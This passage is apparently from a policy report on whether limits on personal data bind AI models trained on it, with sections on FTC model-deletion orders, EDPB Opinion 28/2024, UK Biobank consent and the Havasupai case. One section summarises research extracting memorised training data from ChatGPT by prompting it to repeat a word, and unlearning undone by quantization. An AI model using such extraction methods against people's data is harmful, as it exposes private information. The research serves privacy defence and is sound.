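CERRE proposes judging the reform by whether it distinguishes cases in which users and developers want the same thing from those in which they don't. Military use of a game player's scan belongs in the second group if the player would have refused it. According to Cornelißen, Article 88bis leaves that distinction to the balancing test. The Council's February draft suggested asking whether the developer's interest also benefits society, so a regulator would have to decide whether a military drone benefits society. People who agree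 with van den Hoven about Ukraine might decide differently depending on which army uses the drone.

Even if Article 88bis became law, it would not necessarily make the 2026 training lawful. It would give Niantic Spatial a possible legal ground, but under *Digi* a company must also comply with purpose limitation. Unless the final text changes that requirement, using the data for drones would be no more compatible with collecting it for a game than it is now.

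Another of the Council's changes, a new Article 25a, could matter more to defence contractors. It would treat pseudonymised data as not personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people they relate to. If Niantic Spatial replaced account names with codes and sold the statue scans to a contractor that had no means of tracing the players, Niantic Spatial would still be bound by the GDPR when it made the sale, but the contractor could train on the scans without having to comply with it.

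## Whether limits on data bind the models trained on it

Unlike a buyer of pseudonymised scans, a defence contractor that buys only a trained model may receive no data, and so have no recordings to delete or return. If the company that collected the data keeps them but passes on the trained model, does any limit on the data still apply?

US regulators have sometimes made a company destroy a model because the company obtained the training data wrongly, whether or not anyone could recover the data from the model. Under European guidance, the outcome depends more on whether the model still contains personal data.

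### Everalbum's face recognition models

Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, combined millions of its users' pictures with public datasets to develop face recognition software that it sold to other businesses. By 2019 it was also offering the software to the armed forces, though Boing Boing (2019) reported that it had signed only private customers. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, said that the company used the photos only to train an algorithm to identify faces and that customers never received them, according to Euronews (2019). Niantic Spatial defends its models in much the same way.

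The FTC did not accept that keeping the photos in-house settled the matter. Its complaint had two counts: Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and it had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Neither count concerned military customers. The settlement, which became final in May 2021, required the company to destroy three things:

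- photos and videos from users who had asked to close their accounts, within 30 days
- face embeddings, the strings of numbers that describe a face, unless the user had expressly consented to their creation, within 90 days
- any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using images of Ever's users, within 90 days.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. Earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms that owed much of their value to wrongly obtained data. There was one precedent, however, in 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users, to delete algorithms (Mintz, 2024).

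The FTC relied mainly on the company's own statements to check compliance. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required sworn statements that the deletions were done and a sworn report after a year. The agency could also demand records, interview staff or pose as a customer, but the order did not provide for independent inspection of the company's models. The FTC (2021) promised to publish the company's report after a request from the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group.

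The published report has one sentence on the deletions, which confirms that the company sent its statements on time. Paravision (formerly Everalbum) also swore in the report that none of the technology it sells was trained on data from Ever. It says it uses public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area, whose contracts require them to get consent. X-Mode's contracts contained a similar promise, which proved weak evidence of consent.

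The order bound Everalbum, its successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. It did not require Everalbum to recall software from customers. It also let the company keep or disclose a model it had been told to delete if this was "requested by a government agency". That exception appears among rules about preserving evidence and probably serves that purpose, but its wording does not exclude a request from a defence agency. The company would have had to tell the FTC which agency had made the request.

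### WW and an order with no known model

In 2022 the FTC used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app was open to children as young as eight. The companies had collected personal information, including health data, from children under 13 without properly telling their parents or getting their permission. They also paid a $1.5 million penalty. US children's privacy law allows penalties for a first offence, unlike the general law behind the Everalbum case.

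WW and Kurbo had to delete the children's data unless a parent consented, destroy any models or algorithms built from it, and confirm the destruction under oath. But the government had not alleged that any such model existed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The companies may therefore have had no models to destroy. The order's value was in blocking a use of the data that investigators might have missed.

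CyberScoop reported that the FTC had used the remedy in five cases by mid-2023, including one against Amazon's Ring over videos from home security cameras. The 2024 X-Mode order extended it to models made from location data, but not to copies that customers already held.

### South Korea's order and the FTC's retreat

In January 2025 South Korea's data protection regulator went further and ordered Alipay to destroy a model built with data it had received from another company, the payment service Kakao Pay. Kakao Pay had sent its users' data so that Alipay could build a score for Apple estimating whether a customer had enough money to cover App Store purchases. From 2019 to 2024 Kakao Pay sent data on about 40 million people every day, including Android users, who did not need an App Store score.

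The regulator (PIPC, 2025) fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. Kakao Pay challenged its penalty and lost in June 2026. According to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026), the Seoul Administrative Court held that users had agreed to identification, authentication and billing, but not to the transfer or the scoring. The ruling did not concern the order against Alipay, which had both received the data and built the model. A company that had bought only the finished model would be a harder case.

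The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. OkCupid put no restrictions on how Clarifai could use them, and its privacy policy did not allow the transfer. The settlement forbids OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but orders no deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the announcement that people saw deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures".

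Clarifai, which has had contracts with the US military, deleted the material anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC in April and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It did not say how long those models had been in use. Nobody has publicly linked them to its military work, and it is unknown whether later models derived from them survive.

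In another recent settlement, in May 2026, the FTC banned the location broker Kochava from selling or sharing sensitive location data without consent, but left out the ban on using such data that it had imposed on X-Mode. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* (2026) warns that a broker can exploit data without selling them. Under the settlement's wording, Kochava could perhaps train a model on people's visits to clinics and sell the model, as long as it did not disclose the visits.

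### The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024

European regulators disagreed about whether a model can contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store any, so unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model. The European Data Protection Board took a more cautious view that December, in an opinion that Ireland's regulator requested.

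Opinion 28/2024 on AI models says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Whoever assesses these risks has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to reveal information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

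The developer has to back up a claim of anonymity with documents, which might show how it selected and cleaned the data, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Niantic Spatial's statement that its models give no access to the scans is a claim of this kind, but a regulator would want to see the tests that support it.

The EDPB then considered what happens if the training was unlawful:

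| What happens after the unlawful training | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The same company uses a model that still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case; if the company relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test |
| Another company uses a model that still contains personal data | That company should have checked, in proportion to the risk, where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
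| The developer makes the model anonymous before it or another company uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model if that involves no personal data, and the unlawful training does not taint later use |

A defence contractor that bought a model containing personal data would therefore have some duty under the GDPR to ask about the model's origins. It would have no such duty if the model was truly anonymous, even if the developer had mistreated the people who supplied the data.

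This makes sense for a law about personal information, since nobody's privacy is at stake once the information is gone. But it can let a developer keep the benefit of unlawful training, which Chopra wanted to prevent. Under the opinion, regulators can still punish the training itself by fining the developer and, if milder steps would not be enough, ordering it to erase the dataset or even the model. The opinion does not address whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, so it leaves open whether a game company may train a military model on its players' scans.

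### Can anyone get the training data back out?

Whether a model is anonymous depends partly on what attackers can extract from it. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, some containing people's contact details. OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a chat assistant, and that training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

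Models memorise some training data much more fully than the rest. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that one version of Llama had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but that even the largest models had not memorised most books. Text that appears many times in the training data is much more likely to be memorised. A single frame of a statue is therefore less likely to be memorised than a famous book.

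The stored map in a visual positioning system is more revealing. *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* (Francesco Pittaluga and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to turn maps back into recognisable pictures of the places, including the insides of rooms. The maps were made of three-dimensional points, each with a numerical description of its appearance. A company could delete every video of a player's flat and still hold a map from which someone could reconstruct a picture of the living room.

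### Can a contributor prove that a model used their data?

A membership test tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have seen. The tester measures the model's error ℓ on the record x and compares two probabilities:

Λ = p(ℓ | x was in the training set) / p(ℓ | x was not in the training set)

A large Λ suggests that the developer used the record. To estimate the two probabilities, the tester trains many similar models, some with x and some without it. Training so many models is expensive, and an outsider rarely knows enough about the original training to imitate it.

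Even well-resourced tests of whether a particular record was used in training give weak results on large models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters to try such a test. In realistic conditions it scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. That may be enough to show that a model leaks some information, but it would not persuade a court that one person's scan was in the training set.

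Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that proof requires knowing how often the test would wrongly flag a model that had not used the data. Nobody can measure that without a comparable model trained without the data. A publisher can avoid this problem by adding a randomly chosen mark to its data before release, keeping many similar marks unused, and later checking whether the model responds unusually strongly to the added mark compared with the unused ones. An app that collects scans could do this, but a player who uploaded an ordinary video in 2021 could not add a mark afterwards. For most contributors, the developer's own records remain the best evidence.

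### What unlearning removes

Machine unlearning tries to remove a training example's influence without retraining the whole model. The ideal result is a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained without the example. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data achieves this but can be extremely expensive.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed an exact method of removing data that takes less computation than retraining the whole system. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. The developer has to set this up before training, and splitting the data can make the system less accurate.

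Approximate methods alter the finished model. The simplest reverses the training step, shifting the parameters so that the error on the unwanted example grows:

θ′ = θ + η ∇L(θ; x, y)

Unlearning an example does not return the model to its earlier state, because every later training step started from parameters that the example had already changed. It can also damage what the model learned from other data. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to avoid such damage. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. When the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a routine way to make a model run on smaller machines, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

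A military user might well compress a model this way to fit it on a drone. A regulator that accepts unlearning instead of deletion should therefore test the model in the form customers will run.

### Fine-tuning and successor models

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data. The new model starts from parameters that the old data helped to set, and the phrase "in whole or in part" in the Everalbum order seems broad enough to cover it. An investigator who can compare the two models' parameters may be able to prove that one was derived from the other, but this gets harder with further training.

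In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an old one. The new model may share no parameters with the old one and may never process the original photos, yet much of its ability comes from those photos. A company can also use an old model to label new images, delete that model, and train a replacement on the labeled images. It is debatable whether the replacement was "developed using" the original photos, and a search of its training set would not find them. There is no evidence that Paravision did this, but a sworn statement that covered only training images would not rule it out.

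A defence contractor that fine-tunes a commercial model on classified data may be unable to show the resulting model to a civilian regulator or to the original developer.

### Records and licences that travel with a model

A provenance record lists the sources of training data, the permissions attached to that data, and the earlier models a developer built on. Khlaaf and colleagues favour tracing data this way over controlling computing power or the release of model parameters. They also argue that foundation models give an enemy new ways to attack military systems. An army might therefore want to know a model's origins for its own protection, even if it cares little about contributors' consent.

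Such records are only as good as the information in them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent of them. A record also has to include the purpose people agreed to, because "licensed user content" could describe either a scan given for a game or one given for a military project.

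A model licence can restrict how recipients use the model. Some Responsible AI Licences list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to impose the same restrictions. But the developer writes the list and can change it or grant exceptions, as Meta did when it opened Llama to US defence users. Whether copyright protects a model's parameters is also unsettled. If copyright does not protect them, the restrictions bind only those who agreed to them.

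Under export controls, a legal limit on a component can extend to the finished product. Khlaaf and colleagues note that foreign-made goods may fall under US export rules if controlled American content makes up 25 per cent or more of them. Such a threshold can't be applied to a model, because nobody can say what percentage of it comes from Pokémon Go data. Export controls would also mainly stop sales to rival states, whereas many contributors object to sales to their own country's army or an ally's.

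### Who can enforce a limit against an army?

The developer has the most practical power over how a model is used. If a military customer uses the model over the internet, the developer can monitor its use and cut off access. The developer loses most of that control once the customer has the parameters on its own classified network. Paravision, which sells to defence and intelligence agencies, forbids the use of its software in lethal autonomous weapons and limits defence sales outside the United States to close allies and other democracies. The FTC did not require these rules, and Ever's former users cannot enforce them.

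Under US federal law, a developer that sues the government for breaking a copyright licence can claim compensation but cannot get a court to stop the use. The same rule protects contractors who act with the government's authorisation. Contributors would usually have no claim under the licence because they are not parties to it.

Regulators can act against the companies that supply an army more easily than against the army itself. The FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices cover people and companies, not the Pentagon, and the GDPR does not apply to a European army's national security work. A regulator could order a supplier to destroy its copy of a model and stop selling it. If the army already had its own copy, only its government, its parliament or a court with jurisdiction over it could make the army stop using the model.

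## Broad consent in biobanks: UK Biobank

Biobanks ask donors for broad consent, which covers a range of unspecified future uses, within stated limits and under continuing oversight. This is broader than the permission Niantic sought from players, which was to use their scans to make better games, but narrower than Premise's terms, which let it use contributors' photographs for any purpose. UK Biobank, a charity that holds samples and health data from about 500,000 people in Britain, has relied on broad consent since 2006, and there have been several public disputes over what that consent allows.

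### Why biobanks cannot name each study

UK Biobank recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. It stored their blood, saliva and urine, mostly for later analysis, and has followed their health through medical records since. In 2019 public funders, the medical charity Wellcome and four companies paid to sequence every participant's whole genome, according to UK Biobank (2026). Someone who joined in 2007 could agree to genetic tests in general, but nobody could have told them about the sequencing project or the AI models that researchers might later train on its results.

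Lyle, a researcher at the University of Oxford, notes that health research usually relies on people agreeing once to specific activities. This works for a drug trial with a fixed plan, but a biobank may run for decades.

### What participants agreed to

UK Biobank participants tapped "I agree" beside seven statements on a touchscreen and then signed. The *Consent Form* (2006) allowed the charity to store and use their samples and health records "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". Participants gave up all rights to the samples and accepted that they would earn nothing if a company used the samples to develop a treatment.

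UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) stated that approved researchers might work in other countries or for "commercial companies looking for new treatments". Participants could not give "permission for some, but not other, types of research", so anyone who objected to one kind of study had to accept it or stay out.

UK Biobank also promised in the leaflet that it would remove identifying details before researchers received any data, and that researchers would have to publish their results. Insurance companies and employers would not get "any individual's information, samples or test results". Police and security services would get access only if a court forced UK Biobank to give it.

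These limits distinguish the agreement from blanket consent. They would rule out using the data to design a weapon, and an intelligence agency would need a court order to look someone up. They don't exclude armed forces as such. A military hospital could use the data to study heart disease, and a study of how long pilots can safely go without sleep might also count as health-related.

### Access, oversight and withdrawal

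Researchers who want the data go through four stages:

1. UK Biobank checks that their institution has a record of health research and is not under sanctions, and vets the researchers themselves.
2. They describe their project and confirm that it is health-related and in the public interest. UK Biobank's Access Committee can refer difficult applications to an Ethics Advisory Committee or a group of participants.
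3. The institution signs a contract, normally for three years, that forbids it to sell or share the data and requires it to delete any copies at the end.
4. The researchers report every year, publish their findings and return their results to UK Biobank, which compares the publications with the approved project.

A project does not need its own approval from a research ethics committee, because UK Biobank holds a general approval that covers it.

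Until 2024, researchers could download the data to their own computers. Since then, most have had to use UK Biobank's online platform, where they could export their results but were not supposed to export participants' records. They could presumably have exported a trained model as one of those results.

Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. They can ask UK Biobank to stop contacting them, to stop collecting new health records as well, or to stop using their data and samples altogether. Even the last option does not remove their data from completed analyses, which would probably include any model trained before the withdrawal.

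About 2,000 people, or 0.4 per cent, have withdrawn completely. This does not show that everyone else approves of every use, because about 57,000 participants have died and others may not know which studies have used their data.

### Can people consent to uses nobody has thought of?

Defenders of broad consent argue that people can understand an open-ended agreement if someone explains that it is open-ended. A biobank donor can decide to trust a system to choose the studies, just as a blood donor lets others choose the patient. In *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?* (2006), Mats Hansson and colleagues argue that allowing such consent respects people's autonomy more than prohibiting it. Under a ban, someone who wants to support medical research in general would have no way to do so.

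A second argument is that researchers receive data without names, so a study cannot easily harm the donor. But donors may also have moral, religious or cultural concerns about how researchers use a donation, which *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) calls "non-welfare interests". Removing names does not address these concerns. A donor who opposes abortion may object to helping develop new abortion methods even if nobody can trace the sample to them, much as a Pokémon Go player may object to helping build a military system. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona had objections of this kind to research on their blood.

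De Vries and colleagues argue that consent is inadequate if a biobank leaves out information that would affect people's decisions. Defenders of broad consent can reply that a biobank cannot disclose what it does not know, which is a good answer for diseases nobody has discovered yet but a weaker one for foreseeable kinds of use. Although UK Biobank could not have listed its future studies in 2006, it could have told people whether it would accept applications from insurance consultants or military laboratories.

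### What American adults said about biological weapons

De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues tested how much these concerns matter in a survey of US adults in June 2014. They contacted 2,654 members of a nationally representative panel and analysed answers from 1,599, a response rate of 60 per cent. Respondents read about an imaginary biobank whose donors would not choose the studies. A committee would check that each study was well designed, protected privacy and would help society. The researchers called this blanket consent, but the committee's review makes it closer to the consent UK Biobank asks for.

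Respondents rated their willingness to donate on a six-point scale, then rated it again for seven kinds of research that might trouble some people. One was work on vaccines against new biological weapons, and the researchers warned that the government might have to make such weapons itself in the process.

| Research that might use the donation | Willing to donate |
|---|---|
| None specified | 68% |
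| Stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| Evolution of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Vaccines against biological weapons | 56.5% |
| Patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

All the falls were statistically significant, but the small rise for stem cells was not. Of the 1,083 people who were willing at first, 70 per cent became unwilling in at least one scenario.

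The possibility of biological weapons research put off a substantial minority of respondents, although most would still have donated. Company profits put off about as many. Views on abortion strongly predicted who objected to abortion research, but neither those views nor political leanings predicted who objected to the weapons scenario, so a biobank could not assume that objections would come from only one political camp.

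The scenario combines vaccines, which protect people, with weapons, so the survey does not show how people would react to either alone. It also did not cover navigation systems or surveillance. Respondents read beforehand that some research might conflict with donors' beliefs, which may have prompted objections. The question was also hypothetical, and De Vries and colleagues point out that real donors may behave differently, though partly because they feel pressure to agree in a clinic.

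### Tiered, dynamic and meta consent

Several alternatives to broad consent would give donors more say. Under tiered consent, donors choose from a list which types of research to allow. Under dynamic consent, the biobank keeps in contact with donors, usually online, and they decide on new uses as they arise. Meta consent, which the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed, lets people decide in advance how they want to be asked. For example, someone might give broad consent for university research but want a separate request for each commercial study.

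In the same survey, respondents judged five consent policies after reading a short description of each. The results appear in De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*:

| Policy | Drawback in the description | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended consent with committee review | Donors do not control how researchers use samples | 44% | 38% |
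| The same, with a warning about moral concerns | Fewer people may donate | 28% | 4% |
| The same, with information about current projects and a chance to withdraw | Withdrawals may leave too few samples | 29% | 6% |
| The same, with a list of research types to exclude | Higher costs may leave less money for research | 35% | 7% |
| Separate consent for every study | Repeated contact, high costs and some studies impossible | 43% | 45% |

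Many people disliked both extremes. The compromises were more popular, and the simplest of them, a plain warning, was as popular as any. However, the description of separate consent listed more drawbacks than the others, which may have made people like it less.

According to UK Biobank's own figures, more than 4,000 projects received downloaded data between 2012 and mid-2024. If each had needed separate consent, participants would have received about six requests a week. UK Biobank could not have asked those who had died, the 10,000 who want no further contact or the 9,000 whose contact details no longer work. Leaving these people out might have made its results less representative, and assuming they agreed would have meant relying on broad consent again.

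Dynamic consent can avoid much of this by asking participants only about new kinds of use, or by letting them set preferences and change them later. It still needs a secure system that runs for decades, and people who rarely go online may stop taking part in decisions.

Tiered consent is easier to run, but the biobank has to anticipate what people will care about when it writes the list. Each exclusion also changes which samples a study can use. Meta consent suits people with strong views about some uses and none about others. However, it requires the biobank to run several consent systems at once, and donors have to make choices about types of research they may know little about.

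A biobank could avoid most of these burdens for military research by excluding it altogether or by giving donors one extra box to tick. The biobank would still have to define military research, and the pilots' sleep study would be no easier to classify.

### Recital 33 of the GDPR

Recital 33 of the GDPR acknowledges that researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. It therefore allows people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research meets recognised ethical standards. People should also be able to consent to only some areas of research, or parts of a project, as far as the purpose allows.

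A recital helps to interpret the law but cannot override it, so consent must still be specific. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB interprets Recital 33 narrowly, especially for sensitive data such as health records. Researchers who cannot fully specify their purpose at the start may describe it in more general terms. But the EDPB suggests that they ask for further consent before later stages and keep people informed as the research develops, which is closer to dynamic consent than to consent given once in 2007.

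UK Biobank does not let participants choose among types of research, which fits awkwardly with the recital's preference for partial consent. But the recital does not determine whether UK Biobank's work is lawful, because its legal ground for using personal data is public interest, not consent. UK Biobank tells participants that it still follows the consent they gave, and when the GDPR took effect in 2018, it assured them that the basis of their participation had not changed. The consent form therefore matters mainly as an ethical commitment and as evidence of what participants can reasonably expect.

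### Insurers and the meaning of "any individual's information"

In November 2023, The Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with companies linked to the insurance industry. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, called the article "extremely misleading", according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge*. UK Biobank said that all participants had agreed to let approved researchers use their de-identified data for health-related research in the public interest, and that these researchers could work for any type of commercial organisation.

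The leaflet supports part of this reply, since it mentioned commercial companies. But it also promised that insurers would not receive "any individual's information". UK Biobank evidently takes this to mean information that identifies someone. A participant could just as reasonably have taken it to mean that insurers would receive no records about individuals, named or not. The leaflet's only example of a commercial user, a company looking for treatments, would not have corrected that impression.

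Neither reading covers models trained on participants' records. If a university trained such a model to predict illness and sold it to an insurer, the insurer could use it to set other people's premiums without receiving any individual's information. A promise about who receives data does not cover this, so a biobank that wants to keep insurers or armed forces from benefiting needs a separate rule about models.

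### Researchers in China and disputed claims of misuse

The Guardian later reported on access to UK Biobank by researchers in China. UK Biobank says participants agreed to make their data available to researchers around the world on equal terms. It had sought Chinese users and held a meeting in Beijing in 2019 to encourage them. It also discussed certain categories of applicants with British government bodies, including the National Protective Security Authority, which advises on threats to national security.

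UK Biobank told participants about foreign researchers, so their consent covered Chinese universities and hospitals as well as American ones. But it did not explain in the leaflet what would happen if a foreign government demanded the data from a researcher. Its promise not to give security services access unless a court ordered it covered only its own conduct, so it could not bind another state.

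The Guardian reported in 2024 that "race scientists" claimed to have obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replied that it had never approved any of the people named and had found no evidence of misuse. It also said that technical details in the newspaper's evidence, such as a file type UK Biobank did not use, cast doubt on the claims. The lack of approval is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024, because by 2026 unapproved people were known to have obtained data through colleagues' accounts, though this does not show that the people in the Guardian's story did so.

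### The data exposures of 2026

In March 2026 The Guardian found that researchers had accidentally published UK Biobank participants' de-identified data online dozens of times. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. With a volunteer's permission, a reporter found their hospital records using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

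UK Biobank replied that it first discovered such a leak in 2022 and had since introduced compulsory training and a tool to check researchers' code before publication. It also stresses that it knows of nobody who has been identified without their cooperation. But the volunteer supplied only facts that a relative or employer might already know, so the test does suggest a real risk.

A more serious breach followed in April. An anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, one of them covering all 500,000 people. It traced data to projects at Chinese hospitals. Two of the hospitals said that people not registered on the projects had used colleagues' accounts to export records from UK Biobank's platform.

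Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank banned the institutions it held responsible. It believes nobody bought the data, although a contractor it hired to investigate obtained some participants' records through one listing. UK Biobank does not know the sellers' motives or who stood to benefit, and it could not independently check much of what the hospitals told it. No source links the listings to an army or intelligence agency.

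Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises the British government on the use of health data, said she was "profoundly concerned". Collins (2026) apologised "unreservedly" to participants. UK Biobank closed its platform and promised to check every file that researchers wanted to export. It planned to readmit existing projects in stages from September, at first without downloads, according to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*.

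UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported in June that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting downloaded data after their contracts expired. As with X-Mode's customers, a contractual promise was weak protection when nobody checked whether it was kept. The committee also saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. It reported no case of this happening, but such a model would be much closer to a copy of the data than to an ordinary research result.

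*Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, by the campaign group medConfidential, called the report "neither comprehensive nor forensic". The committee did include two outside members of UK Biobank's information governance committee and took advice from an independent risk expert. But its chair sat on UK Biobank's board, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, who was also among the executives it interviewed. medConfidential also objects that researchers can now use data once reserved for pandemic research for other studies, a change of purpose that does not depend on any leak.

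Few participants left after these disputes. UK Biobank counted 31 confirmed withdrawals after the insurance story and 166 after the reports about China. By 22 May 2026, another 158 people had confirmed their withdrawal over the Xianyu listings, of the roughly 425,000 UK Biobank had contacted. Those who left could not retrieve data that strangers had already copied.

### What defenders of broad consent require

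Hansson and colleagues regard broad consent as valid only if the biobank handles personal information safely, lets donors withdraw and has an ethics committee approve every new study. Christine Grady and colleagues (2015), in *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples*, report the conclusions of a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health. The participants supported broad consent combined with oversight of later research and, where feasible, continuing information for donors.

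UK Biobank meets these conditions unevenly:

- **Safe handling.** It removed names and other direct identifiers, but for years it let researchers keep copies that it could not control.
- **Withdrawal.** Participants can stop future use without giving a reason, though UK Biobank cannot guarantee the deletion of every copy or undo completed research.
- **Ethical review.** UK Biobank checks every application, but its general ethics approval replaces the separate committee decision on each study that Hansson and colleagues require.
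- **Continuing information.** It publishes summaries of approved projects, so participants can look up what researchers are doing. De Vries and colleagues also want biobanks to make such information easy to find, so that donors with moral objections can decide whether to withdraw.

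## Samples used beyond what donors understood: the Havasupai and BGI cases

UK Biobank told its volunteers that it could not name the studies they would contribute to. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona thought they were giving blood for diabetes research, and women who took a prenatal test made by the Chinese company BGI mainly wanted to know about their pregnancy. Both groups had signed forms that arguably allowed much broader uses.

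### The diabetes project

More than half of the adults in the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, had type 2 diabetes, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. In 1989 members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU), to help find out why the disease was spreading. Researchers had found a genetic link to diabetes in another tribe, so Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist. In May 1990 the tribal council authorised them to look for such a link among the Havasupai. Blood has spiritual significance for the tribe, but people gave it because they believed they "might get a cure", according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*.

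The consent form allowed the researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders" and was not limited to diabetes. About 400 people signed it between 1990 and 1994, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* puts the number of donors at about 230 and says the researchers never sought written informed consent, although it quotes the same form.

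The researchers found no genetic link to diabetes and dropped that work in 1991 without telling the tribe. They went on collecting blood, used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration, and shared samples with other institutions. Carletta Tilousi, one of the donors, found out in 2003 at a doctoral dissertation presentation.

The form's wording gave the researchers their best defence for the schizophrenia study, because schizophrenia is a behavioural or medical disorder. ASU's ethics board had also approved research on schizophrenia, as well as on diabetes. A study of inbreeding might qualify under the form if it aimed to explain disease, but migration is not a disorder. Donors said they would have refused the schizophrenia study because mental illness carried a heavy stigma in the tribe.

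### A lawsuit that never reached the question of consent

The tribe and individual members sued the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs ASU, in 2004. They alleged a lack of informed consent, unapproved use of data, and violations of civil rights and medical confidentiality, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*. They also alleged that the researchers had met the tribal council several times and mentioned only diabetes research. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) adds that the donors included children, and that many members of the tribe did not speak English even as a second language. Such donors would have depended on what the researchers told them, regardless of what the consent form allowed.

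The trial court dismissed the claims, finding that the plaintiffs had not followed Arizona's rules on notifying a public body before suing it (Johnsen, 2008, *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents*). The appeals court revived the case in November 2008, but it too ruled only on procedure.

In April 2010 the Board of Regents agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, about $17,000 each if split equally. ASU also agreed to return the blood samples, giving the tribe control over them, and to help build a health clinic and a high school. No court ever decided whether the signed form had covered the later studies.

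### Why the tribe objected as a group

Some of the harm was to individual donors. One woman told the journalist Jana Bommersbach that she had trusted the researchers, "and that was broken". She stopped going to the health clinic in her village, where they had taken her blood.

Other harms affected Havasupai who had not given blood. A finding that the tribe is inbred, or prone to schizophrenia, describes people who refused to take part and children born later. Migration research can also contradict the tribe's account of its origins, which matters to everyone who believes it.

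*Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that samples without donors' names can still lead to stigma if they keep the name of the group they came from. A study of Havasupai migration, for example, needs the group's name. Yet US regulators did not count research on samples that nobody could link to a person as human-subjects research, so the usual protections did not apply.

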